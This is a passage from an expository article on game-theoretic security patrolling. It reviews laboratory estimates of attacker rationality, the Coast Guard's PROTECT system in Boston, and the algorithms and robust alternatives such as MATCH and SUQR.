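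The cause of the gap between 0.55 and 0.76 is unclear because the two groups came from different populations, played different games and earned different amounts. Higher stakes may have made the students more careful, but the effect is far smaller than the logit rule implies when payoffs are measured in money. Assuming the calibration round also paid one cent a point, λ for each cent of prize money was 0.55 for the online workers and about 0.05 for the students. Players seem to have responded to the relative sizes of the payoffs, much as McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey had found.

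### Ten defences against human players

The main test used new players and 70 games, made by pairing each of the seven payoff structures with ten coverages. Each person played 40 games in a balanced order and learned the results only at the end. Players earned 50 cents plus an average bonus of $1.45 for about 28 minutes of work.

Three of the ten coverages were best responses to quantal response attackers, one with λ = 0.76, one with λ = 0.55 and one with an extra term for the least-covered gate. The coverage that assumed a perfectly rational attacker came from DOBSS, the program behind the ARMOR system at the airport. Another coverage was the maximin defence.

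COBRA, the strongest earlier method, came from the pirate experiment. It assumes that the attacker may choose any target whose payoff is within a margin ε of the best one, and it maximises the defender's payoff in the worst case among those targets. It also allows for anchoring, the tendency of people with little evidence to treat all possibilities as equally likely, by assuming that the attacker perceives a weighted average of the true guard schedule and a uniform one, with weight α on the uniform one. In the pirate experiment, when players knew the guards' probabilities in one payoff structure, the defender lost an average of 0.33 points with a version of COBRA and 2.19 with DOBSS.

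The remaining four coverages used prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In its standard form, a gain of C points feels like C^0.88 and a loss of C points like −2.25·C^0.88, so losses hurt more than equal gains please. People also distort probabilities:

π(x) = x^γ / (x^γ + (1 − x)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.64, the attacker treats a 7% chance of meeting a guard as about 15%. The attacker in this model always picks the gate with the highest value of π(x_i)·V(P_a(i)) + π(1 − x_i)·V(R_a(i)), where V is the felt gain or loss. Yang and colleagues used the textbook parameters and a second set, which they fitted to the calibration data by trying 320,000 combinations. For each set, they computed one coverage for an attacker who never errs and a robust one for an attacker who may pick any gate within 2.5 units of the best.

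The table shows the defender's average payoff in the first payoff structure, calculated from the published coverages and choices. The last column shows the number of payoff structures in which the defence for λ = 0.55 did better than each rival at the 10% significance level.

| Defence | Average payoff, first structure | Structures where λ = 0.55 did significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 0.2 | – |
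| Quantal response, λ = 0.55 | 0.1 | – |
| Quantal response, least-covered term | 0.1 | – |
| Robust prospect theory, textbook | −0.2 | 4 of 7 |
| Robust prospect theory, fitted | −0.3 | 7 of 7 |
| COBRA | −0.4 | 5 of 7 |
| Maximin | −0.5 | 7 of 7 |
| Prospect theory, textbook | −0.8 | 7 of 7 |
| Prospect theory, fitted | −1.0 | 6 of 7 |
| Perfect rationality | −1.6 | 6 of 7 |

The perfect-rationality defence did worst here because it made all eight gates worth the same to the attacker and assumed that attackers break ties in the defender's favour. Its computed value of about 2.7 therefore assumed an attack on gate 6, the best gate for the defender. Only 23% of players chose gate 6, while 36% chose gate 8, where the defender expected to lose 4 points. Against a logit attacker, who would have chosen each gate with equal probability, the defender would have lost about 0.8 points, half of what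 it lost against the human players.

COBRA and the robust prospect-theory defences did badly at gates just outside their margin. In the second payoff structure, an attacker at gate 6 could gain 1 point or lose 10, so COBRA left it unguarded. About 14% of players attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points each time. Quantal response defences assume that every gate has some chance of being attacked, and they guarded gate 6 between 16% and 30% of the time.

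The quantal response defences did not outperform the others in every payoff structure. COBRA did equally well in the third, and in the fifth it did worse, but not significantly. The robust prospect-theory defence with textbook parameters performed comparably in the third, fourth and fifth. In the sixth, the perfect-rationality defence lost about 1.0 point per game and the defence for λ = 0.55 lost about 0.7, a difference that was not significant. A small sample may partly explain this. The article reports at least 80 players for every game, but all the published percentages for the sixth structure are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 players.

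Planning for λ = 0.55 and planning for λ = 0.76 gave similar results throughout. The two coverages differ by at most 0.04 at any gate in any of the seven structures. A defender who knew only that λ was in this range would have lost very little by planning for either end.

Results varied least from player to player under the maximin defence, which also usually had the best worst case, because it makes the defender's payoffs as equal as possible across the gates. They varied most under the perfect-rationality and plain prospect-theory defences. The quantal response defences fell in between, with better worst cases than COBRA.

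### Predicting the choices

Yang and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted which gate a player would choose, on choices that had not been used to fit them. The logit model was wrong 67% of the time, exactly as often as perfect rationality. The two had to tie because a logit attacker's most likely target is always the one with the highest U_a. Prospect theory was wrong 71% of the time. Random guessing among the eight gates would be wrong 87.5% of the time, so all of these models did better than chance.

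The logit model predicted how choices spread over the gates much better than perfect rationality did. The average Euclidean distance between predicted and actual shares was 0.22 for λ = 0.55, 0.23 for λ = 0.76 and 0.76 for perfect rationality. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the shares.

Part of this advantage comes from the measure, because a model that puts all players on one gate scores badly whenever they spread out. In the maximin game above, the logit model with λ = 0.45 has a distance of 0.22 and perfect rationality has 0.59. Even a forecast of equal shares for all gates does better than perfect rationality, with 0.47. The defender still needs the whole distribution, though, because attacks on the less popular gates can be the damaging ones. In the second payoff structure, only 14% of players attacked one of the gates, but their attacks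 greatly reduced COBRA's payoff.

### The pull of the least-covered gate

The crowd at gate 8 suggested a second tendency beside noisy payoff-seeking. Gate 8 had a guard only 7% of the time, less than any other gate, but it paid just 2 points. To allow for this, the researchers tried a model that they called quantal response with rank-related expected utility, or QRRU. It multiplies the weight of the least-covered gate by a constant:

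q_i ∝ exp(λ_u·U_a(i) + λ_s·S_i)

S_i is 1 for the gate with the lowest coverage and 0 for the others. The log-likelihood is concave in both parameters, and fitting the calibration data gave λ_u = 0.6 and λ_s = 0.77. The least-covered gate therefore draws 2.2 times as many attacks as it would on payoff alone, as if its payoff were 1.3 points higher.

In the seven original payoff structures, the QRRU defence did about as well as the other two quantal response defences. The researchers then picked four new structures in which its coverage differed most from that of the other two, and had 80 people play the 12 games. In two of the four structures, the other two defences rarely guarded a gate that was nearly worthless to the attacker but meant a large loss for the defender if attacked successfully. In one of these, the logit rule with λ = 0.76 predicts that about 4% of players would attack that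 gate, and 12% did. The QRRU defence covered the gate 35% of the time instead of 13%, and nobody attacked it. The defender's average payoff was significantly higher with QRRU in both structures.

In the other two structures, the defender would have lost only one point if the least-covered gate was attacked, and the three defences performed alike. Players were still drawn to that gate. In one game, 35% chose a gate that had no guard and was worth one point, although another gate was worth 2.36 points on average. Some may have preferred a certain point to a gamble. The logit rule treats such a preference as error, and later models replace U_a with a subjective utility that weighs coverage, reward and penalty separately.

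### What the design leaves out

The screen gave players the exact coverage, which a real attacker would have to infer from watching. Pita, Yang and colleagues (2011) studied that problem in *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games* by having players decide after seeing only five examples of where the guards had stood. Five observations of a gate guarded 44% of the time give an estimate with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, or nearly 4 points in the gate's payoff if 17 points separate the reward from the penalty. That is more than the 2.3 points that λ = 0.55 implies for all errors together.

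When the researchers fitted λ to these choices as if players had known the true coverage, it fell to 0.12. Allowing for anchoring raised it to at most 0.25. Because λ also reflects any difference between the payoffs the analyst calculates and those the player perceives, these estimates don't show that people reason worse after five observations.

Planning for such a low λ could hurt the defender. In the fourth payoff structure, one gate offered the attacker 9 points. The defence for λ = 0.76 covered it 44% of the time, and the defence for λ = 0.12 only 15%. Half of the 18 people who faced the λ = 0.12 defence attacked that gate, where the defender's expected loss was 2.24 points, compared with 0.81 under the λ = 0.76 defence. The group was small, and the differences between defences in this study were not statistically significant, but underestimating λ also hurt the defender more than overestimating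 it in the two-target game.

Holding back the results until the end kept one game from influencing the next, but it also meant that participants couldn't learn from their results, whereas a poacher finds out within days whether a trap has worked. An attacker who expects the defender to fit λ to past attacks also has a motive to choose badly on purpose, which participants in this game did not have.

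The estimate of 0.55 comes from fitting a single λ to 2,800 choices, although 80 people made 35 choices each. A group can contain both careful and careless players, whom no shared λ describes well. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2014), plots how the parameters of a later subjective-utility model varied among 760 players. Pita and colleagues also warn that λ is sensitive to the payoff structure, so a value averaged over seven structures may suit none of them especially well. Defences such as MATCH avoid the problem because they do not use an estimate of λ.

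Researchers still use λ values from laboratory studies. In August 2026 Rahman and colleagues cited human-subject studies that typically find λ between 0.5 and 2, took their own values from such studies, and left estimation from real network intrusions to future work. For defenders without data, they suggest choosing λ based on the kind of attacker expected, or assuming λ = 5. The range of attacker payoffs in their network game is seven or eight times as wide as in the gates game. A successful attack on the most valuable server earns roughly 100 points, compared with 10 for the best gate. After a rough adjustment for the wider range, an attacker with λ = 0.55 in the laboratory would have a λ of about 0.07 in the network game, well below 0.5, the lowest value in their tests of a wrongly assumed λ.

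## Coast Guard patrols in the Port of Boston

Researchers could fit λ to the thousands of choices that players made in the gates game. For ports, Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016) reports that the University of Southern California team working with the US Coast Guard found very little relevant historical data on attacks. The Coast Guard nevertheless adopted PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism), a patrol system that assumes a noisy attacker. A two-month trial began in Boston Harbor on 4 April 2011, according to *From airports to ocean* (2011). In *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013) call PROTECT the first real-world deployment of a quantal response model.

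### The patrol problem

The Coast Guard oversees 361 ports and can't keep a boat at every bridge, ferry terminal and pier. People also tend to schedule patrols in patterns that an observer can learn, which the U.S. Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012) gives as the reason for PROTECT. The Coast Guard started with Boston because of its simple, constrained geography and its mix of important sites, according to Defense Media Network's *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model*.

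In the first version of the model, a boat could go from any target to almost any other. This version would have required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, and it did not account for crews being able to watch several neighbouring targets at once. It also seemed to micromanage the crews. The researchers therefore grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas.

Each patrol is a closed walk, a route through adjacent areas that starts and ends at the base and may pass through the same area more than once. On each visit to an area, the crew performs one of several activities, which in the Boston pilot were querying, observing and passing through. In one published schedule, the boat leaves at 3 pm, goes through areas 5, 6 and 8 to area 9, and returns the same way.

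Longer activities are more likely to catch an attacker, but every patrol has a time limit, so a boat can do a little in many areas or more in a few. The researchers gave each activity an effectiveness, the probability that it stops an attack on a target in that area. Coverage therefore depends on what the crew does as well as on where it goes. If a_j is the probability of sending patrol j, and A_ij is the effectiveness at target i of the best activity on that patrol, then

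x_i = Σ_j a_j·A_ij

A patrol that goes out 40% of the time and stops an attack half the time adds 0.2 to the target's coverage. The formulas for U_a and U_d stay the same.

Contracted risk analysts set the payoffs using factors such as economic damage, injuries and deaths. For simplicity, the researchers made the game zero-sum, with defender payoffs from −10 to 5 and attacker payoffs from −5 to 10. A real attacker might welcome the publicity of a failed attack, but modelling that would have required separate estimates of what the attacker wants. The Coast Guard has proposed relaxing the zero-sum assumption. In a zero-sum game, the defender's best payoff can't rise as the attacker's rationality, λ, increases, so a perfectly rational attacker is the worst case.

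Even nine areas allow a huge number of possible patrols. PROTECT reduces the number by ignoring the order of the stops and keeping only the best activity in each area. Shieh, An and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented example in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*. Area 1 contains targets 1 and 2, area 2 contains target 3, and area 3 contains target 4. The table shows the defender's payoff for an attack on each target.

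| Areas visited | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, short activities | 50 | 30 | 15 | −20 |
| 1 (long activity) and 2 (short) | 100 | 60 | 15 | −20 |
| 1, 2 and 3, short activities | 50 | 30 | 15 | 10 |

The patrol in the top row is never better than the one below it, so the program discards the top one. With patrols of up to 90 minutes, the shorter list cut memory use from 540 to 20 megabytes and running time from 30 seconds to 11.

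After solving the game, PROTECT turns each entry on the short list back into all the routes that match it, chooses one of them with equal probability, and picks a random starting hour. The model does not cover an attacker who watches the boat leave and then strikes somewhere else, and An and colleagues leave real-time surveillance to future work.

### Choosing λ without attack data

The researchers first planned for a perfectly rational attacker. They switched to quantal response after comments from Coast Guard headquarters and a team of mock attackers that the Coast Guard had set up. They then needed a value for λ.

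In discussions with the researchers, Coast Guard experts ruled out a uniformly random attacker (λ = 0) and a perfectly rational one (λ = ∞). With Boston's payoffs, the logit rule predicted that an attacker would choose among the targets almost at random at λ = 0.5 and concentrate on a single target at λ = 4. The researchers took 0.5 to 4 as the plausible range, computed the best strategy for each of several assumed values of λ, and averaged each strategy's payoff over attackers whose true λ was uniformly distributed over that range. The strategy for λ = 1.5 had the highest average.

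The same procedure gives a reasonable compromise in the two-target game, but the gain is small. When the true λ is spread evenly from 0.5 to 4, the best assumed value is about 2.2, and the defender loses 1.987 points on average, compared with 2 for the equalising defence, which ignores λ. Assuming λ = 4 instead raises the average loss by only 0.002 points, but assuming λ = 1 raises it to 2.004, which is worse than the equalising defence.

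The range of λ is a judgement. At its ends, the logit rule makes the attacker's choices look almost random or almost perfectly rational in this game, and no one observed an attacker at either end. Spreading λ evenly over the range also gives the values from 2 to 4 four times as much weight as those from 0.5 to 1, although λ doubles in both intervals. This favours strategies suited to more rational attackers, which is probably safer, because underestimating λ did more harm than overestimating it in the two-target game.

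PROTECT assumes an attacker who chooses more accurately than the laboratory players did. With λ = 1.5, the attacker misjudges each target by about 0.86 points, in a game where the attacker's payoffs span 15 points. The laboratory players, with λ = 0.55, misjudged each gate by about 2.3 points, in games where payoffs spanned 20. Adjusted for the different spans, PROTECT's λ is about twice the laboratory estimate. A terrorist group that plans for months may well choose more carefully than an online worker paid a cent a point, but no data from Boston could confirm this. Shieh and colleagues call the choice of λ a complex issue and a key item for future work.

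### Payoffs as the attacker becomes more rational

To see what happens when the assumed λ is wrong, An and colleagues simulated attackers with true λ from 0 to 6 and computed the defender's expected payoff under four strategies. PROTECT's strategy assumed λ = 1.5, and the strategy for a perfectly rational attacker came from DOBSS, as in the laboratory tests. The two baselines were patrolling uniformly at random and planning for an attacker who strikes uniformly at random.

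The results appear only as a graph, so the ordering of the curves is more reliable than any number read off it. Both baselines do well against a random attacker, but as λ rises their payoffs drop quickly to a very low level on an axis that ends at −2. PROTECT's strategy earns more than the perfect-rationality strategy for λ from 0.5 to 4. Judging by the axes of a companion graph, the payoffs of these two strategies stay between −1.6 and 0 for every λ tested.

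As with the fixed defences in the two-target game, each curve can only fall as λ rises, and it levels off at the defender's payoff at the attacker's favourite target:

- For the perfect-rationality strategy, that limit is the maximin value. The strategy makes several targets equally attractive, so λ has no effect on the payoff once the attacker avoids all the others.
- PROTECT's strategy leaves one target slightly better for the attacker than the rest. Its curve is nearly flat from about λ = 4, where attacks concentrate on that target, and its limit can't be above the maximin value.
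- The baselines ignore either the differences in value between targets or the attacker's response to patrols. They leave valuable targets exposed, and even a moderately rational attacker finds them.

The perfect-rationality strategy must therefore do as well as PROTECT's at some λ above 4, unless the two are equally good only in the limit. In the two-target game, a defence designed for an assumed λ stopped beating the equalising one when the true λ reached 2.04 times the assumed value, or about 3.1 for an assumed 1.5. In Boston, PROTECT's advantage lasted to a λ of at least 4, or 2.7 times the assumed value. A defender who trusts the expert range loses nothing by choosing PROTECT's strategy, but one who fears a nearly perfectly rational attacker would still choose the maximin defence.

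### Noise in observation, execution and payoffs

Attackers can misjudge patrols, crews can be called away, and analysts can be wrong about what an attacker values. Shieh and colleagues simulated each problem separately, averaging over 200 random samples, to compare PROTECT's strategy with one that assumes a perfectly rational attacker.

In the observation test, the attacker misperceived each target's coverage by a random amount of up to 0.1 or 0.2, which raised the defender's payoff under PROTECT's strategy. Suppose the defender loses 2 points if the attacker strikes target 1 and 1 point if the attacker strikes target 2. An attacker who sees the coverage correctly strikes target 1. An attacker who overestimates the coverage there may switch to target 2, so the defender loses only 1 point. An attacker who underestimates it strikes target 1 anyway, and the defender still loses 2. Misperception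 here can only help the defender. Under the perfect-rationality strategy, a mistaken attacker mostly switched between targets that were equally bad for the defender, so the payoff stayed about the same or fell.

Errors in the attacker's observations of coverage have a similar effect to lowering λ. At a target where the attacker's reward and penalty are 15 points apart, an error of 0.2 in coverage changes the perceived payoff by 3 points, far more than the 0.86-point standard deviation of the noise that λ = 1.5 implies. Laboratory players who saw only five examples of where the guards stood appeared less rational than those who knew the exact probabilities. These errors benefit the defender in a zero-sum game, but if the two sides value targets differently, a misled attacker might strike something that matters more to the defender.

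In the execution test, the actual coverage differed from the planned coverage by up to 0.1 or 0.2. The simulated attacker must have responded to the actual coverage, because errors that average zero would otherwise have largely cancelled out. The errors lowered both strategies' payoffs, but PROTECT's strategy earned more than the perfect-rationality strategy at every λ from 0 to 6, and its lead grew with the size of the errors.

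Random errors in coverage hurt the perfect-rationality strategy more because it ties several targets at the defender's lowest payoff. The errors will almost certainly leave one of them with less coverage than planned, and a perceptive attacker will strike that one. If k targets are tied and the errors are independent and uniform between −x and x, the worst-covered target falls short by x(k − 1)/(k + 1) on average. With five tied targets and x = 0.2, the shortfall is 0.13, which lowers the defender's payoff by 2 points if the payoffs for a stopped and a successful attack are 15 points apart. PROTECT's strategy usually has a single weakest target, where an error is as likely to add coverage as to remove it.

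In the payoff test, the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 1 or 1.5 points to the attacker's payoffs. Both strategies then earned more, and PROTECT's again did better. A strategy designed for an attacker who aims for whatever hurts the defender most earns more when the attacker has different values.

All three tests used attackers who follow the logit rule, so they measure how well the strategy performs when its inputs are wrong. They can't show how it would perform against attackers who choose differently, such as the laboratory players who were drawn to the least-covered gate.

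### Computing the patrol probabilities

To find its strategy, PROTECT has to maximise the defender's average payoff over the logit attacker's choices. Write θ_i = exp(λ·R_a(i)), β_i = λ·(R_a(i) − P_a(i)) and α_i = R_d(i) − P_d(i). The defender's payoff is then

Σ_i θ_i·exp(−β_i·x_i)·(P_d(i) + α_i·x_i) / Σ_i θ_i·exp(−β_i·x_i)

Yang and colleagues maximise this ratio with the binary search of GOSAQ, which tests whether any coverage achieves a given payoff r. Because the denominator is always positive, a coverage achieves r if it makes

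Σ_i θ_i·exp(−β_i·x_i)·(r − P_d(i) − α_i·x_i)

zero or negative. Each test therefore means minimising this sum. With payoffs between −10 and 5, 11 tests narrow the best payoff down to an interval of less than 0.01.

The sum is not convex in x. With GOSAQ's change of variable, y_i = exp(−β_i·x_i), it becomes

Σ_i θ_i·(r − P_d(i))·y_i + Σ_i (α_i·θ_i/β_i)·y_i·ln(y_i)

The first part is linear in y, and the second is convex because the second derivative of y·ln(y) is 1/y and the coefficients are positive. The limit on the number of guards, M, becomes Σ_i −ln(y_i)/β_i ≤ M, which is also convex. The problem therefore has only one minimum, and a standard solver can find it.

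This method does not work for Boston, because coverage there must come from an actual mix of patrols. That requirement adds the constraint −ln(y_i)/β_i = Σ_j a_j·A_ij for every target. The constraint is nonlinear, so points between two solutions may not satisfy it.

PASAQ, the algorithm that PROTECT uses, keeps the original variable x, in which the patrol equation is linear. It divides the range of each x_i from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces and replaces the curves exp(−β_i·x_i) and x_i·exp(−β_i·x_i) with straight lines over each piece. Yes-or-no variables ensure that each piece is full before the next begins to fill. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial software can solve to a proven optimum.

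The price is an approximation error. Yang and colleagues prove that PASAQ's strategy falls short of the true optimum by at most

2C₁/K + (C₂ + 1)·ε

where ε is the width at which the binary search stops, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the payoffs and λ. Finer pieces and a longer search therefore bring the strategy as close to the optimum as the user wants. The constants can be enormous, however, because both contain a factor exp(β), with β the largest of the β_i. At λ = 1.5, a single target whose attacker payoffs are 15 points apart gives a factor of nearly 6 billion. The proof shows that the method converges but says little about how accurate it is with ten pieces.

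Experiments give better evidence of its accuracy. Yang and colleagues generated 50 random games for each setting and found that PASAQ with more than about ten pieces matched GOSAQ almost exactly. Local search from 20 or 100 random starting points was slower than both when guards could protect any combination of targets, and it found worse strategies. With restricted schedules, PASAQ handled 200 targets and 12,000 possible schedules in under four minutes, while GOSAQ's running time grew exponentially. Local search is still used, for example in the network study by Rahman and colleagues.

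Later work extends the approach beyond security games. In *Dinkelbach-Type Algorithm for Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2020), Černý, Lisý and colleagues show that the binary search is a case of a general method for maximising ratios, which Werner Dinkelbach published in 1967, and apply it to any two-player game in which both sides choose from a list of actions. For the logit rule in large games, gradient ascent could not match their solutions even when it ran 153 times as long. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) used the method in a game-playing system. In *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form Games*, Černý, Lisý and colleagues prove that finding the best commitment is NP-hard when a noisy opponent makes a series of decisions, so no one knows an algorithm that solves every such game efficiently.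 In their small example, the best commitment switches from always playing one action against an opponent with λ = 0.33 to always playing the other against an opponent with λ = 0.83.

### What happened in the harbour

An and colleagues compare patrols before and after PROTECT. In several weeks of schedules made by people, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another. Important areas got more visits than less important ones on some days and fewer on others, although their importance stayed the same. With PROTECT, patrols were no longer scarce on one day, and the more important areas got more visits throughout the week. The published graphs omit the numbers of visits for security reasons.

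The Coast Guard's mock attackers, who were assigned to think like people with ties to al-Qaeda, assessed the port before and after the change and concluded that deterrence had improved. Crews reported some illicit activity in the port, where there had been no documented reports before. Companies there said "the Coast Guard seems to be everywhere, all the time", although the number of boats and crews had not increased. The Coast Guard judged the system a success.

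Users still doubted the randomness. One noticed that no patrol had started at 4 am or 4 pm in 60 days and asked whether the program was faulty. The program was working correctly. With one start a day, drawn evenly from 24 hours, any given hour has about an 8% chance of never coming up in 60 days, so on average almost two hours will be missing. The researchers eventually wrote a briefing on probability for non-specialists.

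This evidence supports randomised patrols weighted by the value of the targets, but we can learn almost nothing about λ from it. A patrol strategy designed against a perfectly rational attacker would also have removed the weekly pattern and favoured the important areas. The evaluation compared PROTECT with human schedulers, but at the same time the Coast Guard redrew the patrol areas, redefined the crews' activities and gave them better guidance on how to patrol. More reports of illicit activity could reflect more vigilant crews or more crime. The evaluators included the system's developers and Coast Guard staff who had worked on it.

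Estimating λ would require a record of which targets attackers chose under known coverage, and there was none for the harbour. The mock attackers could have supplied a substitute by choosing targets under several patrol strategies, but the published results include only their overall judgement of deterrence.

### Later use of the system

The Coast Guard extended PROTECT from Boston to New York in early 2012, and The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* reports a further extension to Los Angeles and Long Beach. The Coast Guard described its work in those ports as expansion and testing before a service-wide release. In June 2016 Milind Tambe, who directed the research group, told Route Fifty that PROTECT was in use in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston and that the Coast Guard was considering wider deployment. It is unclear whether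 the Coast Guard still uses it ten years later.

A λ of 1.5 may not suit these other ports, because the experts' range of 0.5 to 4 depends on how Boston's targets compare. In a port with a few targets far more valuable than the rest, even an attacker with λ = 0.5 would look selective, so the researchers would have to re-examine the range.

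## Laboratory trials of a defence that needs no rationality estimate

Laboratory estimates of λ ranged from 0.12 to 0.76, depending on what players knew about the guards, and in Boston there were no attacks from which to estimate it. In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues (2012) proposed a method, MATCH, that doesn't need the estimate. It limits how much the defender can lose from each possible attacker error, without predicting how often attackers err.

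### A limit on the cost of a mistake

Let q be the attacker's best target under a given coverage, and let γ be the payoff the defender expects from an attack there. MATCH chooses the coverage that makes γ as large as possible, subject to a condition on every other target j:

γ − U_d(j) ≤ β·(U_a(q) − U_a(j))

The left side is what the defender loses if the attacker strikes j instead of q, and the right side is β times what the attacker gives up by doing so. With β = 1, an attacker who gives up two points can reduce the defender's payoff by at most two. The condition exempts targets that are always guarded, since their coverage can't be increased.

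At β = 0 the defender accepts no loss from any deviation, which gives the maximin guarantee. When β is very large, the condition hardly constrains the defender, which gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Because β is a ratio of payoffs to payoffs, it stays the same if both sides' payoffs double, whereas λ would have to halve.

In a zero-sum game β has no effect. The defender gains whatever the attacker loses by a mistake, so the condition always holds and MATCH returns the maximin defence. MATCH would therefore not have improved on the perfect-rationality strategy in Boston's zero-sum game.

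A general-sum example shows how MATCH differs from planning for a λ. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2013), in *Monotonic Maximin*, use a game with one guard and three targets:

| Target | Attacker, no guard | Attacker, guard present | Defender, no guard | Defender, guard present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −10 | −10 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | −4 | −8 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | −10 | −10 | 2 |

Target 2 attracts the attacker most, and the defender can tolerate an attack there if the guard is often present. The next table lists the best coverage under four approaches and the defender's payoff against three attackers.

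| Defence | Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.75 | Perfect attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | 15%, 64%, 21% | −3.80 | −3.80 | 3.51 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.75 | 23%, 48%, 29% | −2.61 | −0.35 | 0.72 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 26%, 40%, 34% | −2.61 | −1.02 | −0.79 |
| Maximin | 33%, 20%, 47% | −4.38 | −4.38 | −4.38 |

(The 3.51 requires the attacker to break a three-way tie in the defender's favour.)

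Under the quantal response coverage, an attacker who strikes target 1 instead of target 2 lowers their own payoff by 3.2 points and the defender's by 6.8. The plan allows this because such an attack is unlikely under the logit rule. MATCH doesn't use that probability, so it moves coverage from target 2 to the other two targets. Rahman and colleagues describe the difference as limiting the harm from deviations versus weighting it by probability.

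If attackers follow the logit rule with λ = 0.75, MATCH, the more cautious defence, earns 0.67 points less than the quantal response defence. If targets 1 and 3 instead have twice the weight the rule gives them and target 2 has half, MATCH does better, earning −1.60 against −2.23 for the quantal response defence.

MATCH also guarantees that, against any noisy attacker, the defender gets on average at least γ minus β times the attacker's average shortfall. This follows from averaging MATCH's condition over the attacker's choices. A logit attacker's average shortfall is at most ln(n)/λ, so the guarantee covers every λ, though it weakens as λ falls.

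The planner still has to choose β by judgement. In this game, β = 2.2 gives almost exactly the coverage that the planner chose for λ = 0.75. The case for MATCH therefore depends on whether one value of β works better across many games than one value of λ does.

### MATCH against quantal response

Pita and colleagues tested this with the eight-gate treasure game, fixing β at 1. Players on Mechanical Turk earned 15 cents a point on a sample of their games and saw each result immediately. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the obvious choice in two check games, where the gate with the best payoffs had a guard only 5% of the time. In all, 363 people played 8,823 games.

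The first four payoff structures came from the earlier experiments. In these, the two defences differed by at most 12.6 percentage points at any gate, yet MATCH did significantly better in two structures and as well in the other two. For a broader test, the researchers generated 1,000 structures, in which the two sides' payoffs ranged from uncorrelated to strongly opposed, and picked 100 for which the two defences ranged from nearly identical to very different. The quantal response defence assumed λ = 0.75.

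MATCH performed significantly better in 42 of the 100 structures and significantly worse in 6. The other 52 showed no significant difference, but with 25 to 42 players per structure, the trials may have missed some real differences.

The logit rule also predicted the choices badly. A chi-squared test, which checks whether observed counts could plausibly have come from a predicted distribution, rejected it in 83 structures. Even in the 17 where the test did not reject the rule, the quantal response defence won only three times and MATCH won twice.

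A poor choice of λ could have caused these results, so the researchers took 15 of the 42 structures that MATCH had won and fitted a separate λ to the choices in each. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. Another 41 people then played against MATCH and the refitted defences. MATCH won 8 of the 15 and tied 7, and the chi-squared test rejected the logit rule in all 15.

This is good evidence that a better estimate of λ couldn't have fixed the quantal response defence in the structures where it failed. It is weaker evidence about the other 85 structures, which the researchers did not retest. The players had passed the check games, so the estimate of 0.01 probably doesn't mean they were choosing at random. More likely they were following something other than expected payoff, which appeared as noise in the fit. A defender who plans for λ = 0.01 then ignores how attackers respond to guards.

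### Replacing expected payoff

MATCH's success raised the question of whether modelling the attacker was worthwhile. *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games* (Nguyen, Pita and colleagues, 2013) suggested that the problem with such models was their assumption that people's noisy choices follow expected payoff.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the logit rule and changed what goes into it. Their model, subjective utility quantal response or SUQR, replaces U_a with a weighted sum of three of the five numbers that a player sees for each gate, namely the coverage and the player's own reward and penalty:

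Û_a(i) = w₁·x_i + w₂·R_a(i) + w₃·P_a(i)

q_i = exp(Û_a(i)) / Σ_k exp(Û_a(k))

Expected payoff multiplies the chance of a guard by the penalty and the chance of no guard by the reward, then adds the two. SUQR only adds weighted terms for coverage, reward and penalty. This makes it a poor rule for choosing bets, but it may fairly describe how someone judges a target after a quick look at a few numbers.

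The researchers fitted the weights to ten games that 33 people had played in the MATCH trials, and got w₁ = −9.85, w₂ = 0.37 and w₃ = 0.15. With these weights, ten percentage points more coverage cuts the odds of an attack on a gate by 63%, an extra point of reward raises them by 45%, and a penalty one point milder raises them by 16%. The corresponding figures are 57%, 61% and 33% for an expected-payoff attacker with λ = 0.76, at a gate guarded three eighths of the time and with 11 points between reward and penalty. The players responded more to guards and less to rewards and penalties than this attacker would, which fits the earlier experiments, where many players attacked the least-covered gate.

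SUQR passed the chi-squared test on 51% of the 100 structures from the MATCH trials, compared with 8% for the logit rule with λ = 0.76. Adding the defender's reward and penalty to SUQR's sum lowered its pass rate to 44%.

SUQR still makes mistakes. In the maximin game from the earlier experiments, far more players chose gate 6 than gate 7, but the fitted weights predict about 9% for gate 6 and 23% for gate 7. Expected payoff also ranked these two gates in the wrong order.

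Nguyen and colleagues then computed the best defence against a SUQR attacker and tested it on 547 people in 11,102 games. They used 22 new payoff structures, chosen so that the competing defences differed. They also built stronger versions of MATCH. One measured the attacker's sacrifice in subjective utility instead of expected payoff. Another tuned β by trying 100 values between 0 and 5 and keeping the one that did best against a simulated SUQR attacker, and the strongest did both.

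| Players and game | Opponent of the SUQR defence | SUQR won | No significant difference | SUQR lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH, β = 1 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH with subjective utility | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH with tuned β | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH with both | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | MATCH, β = 1 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
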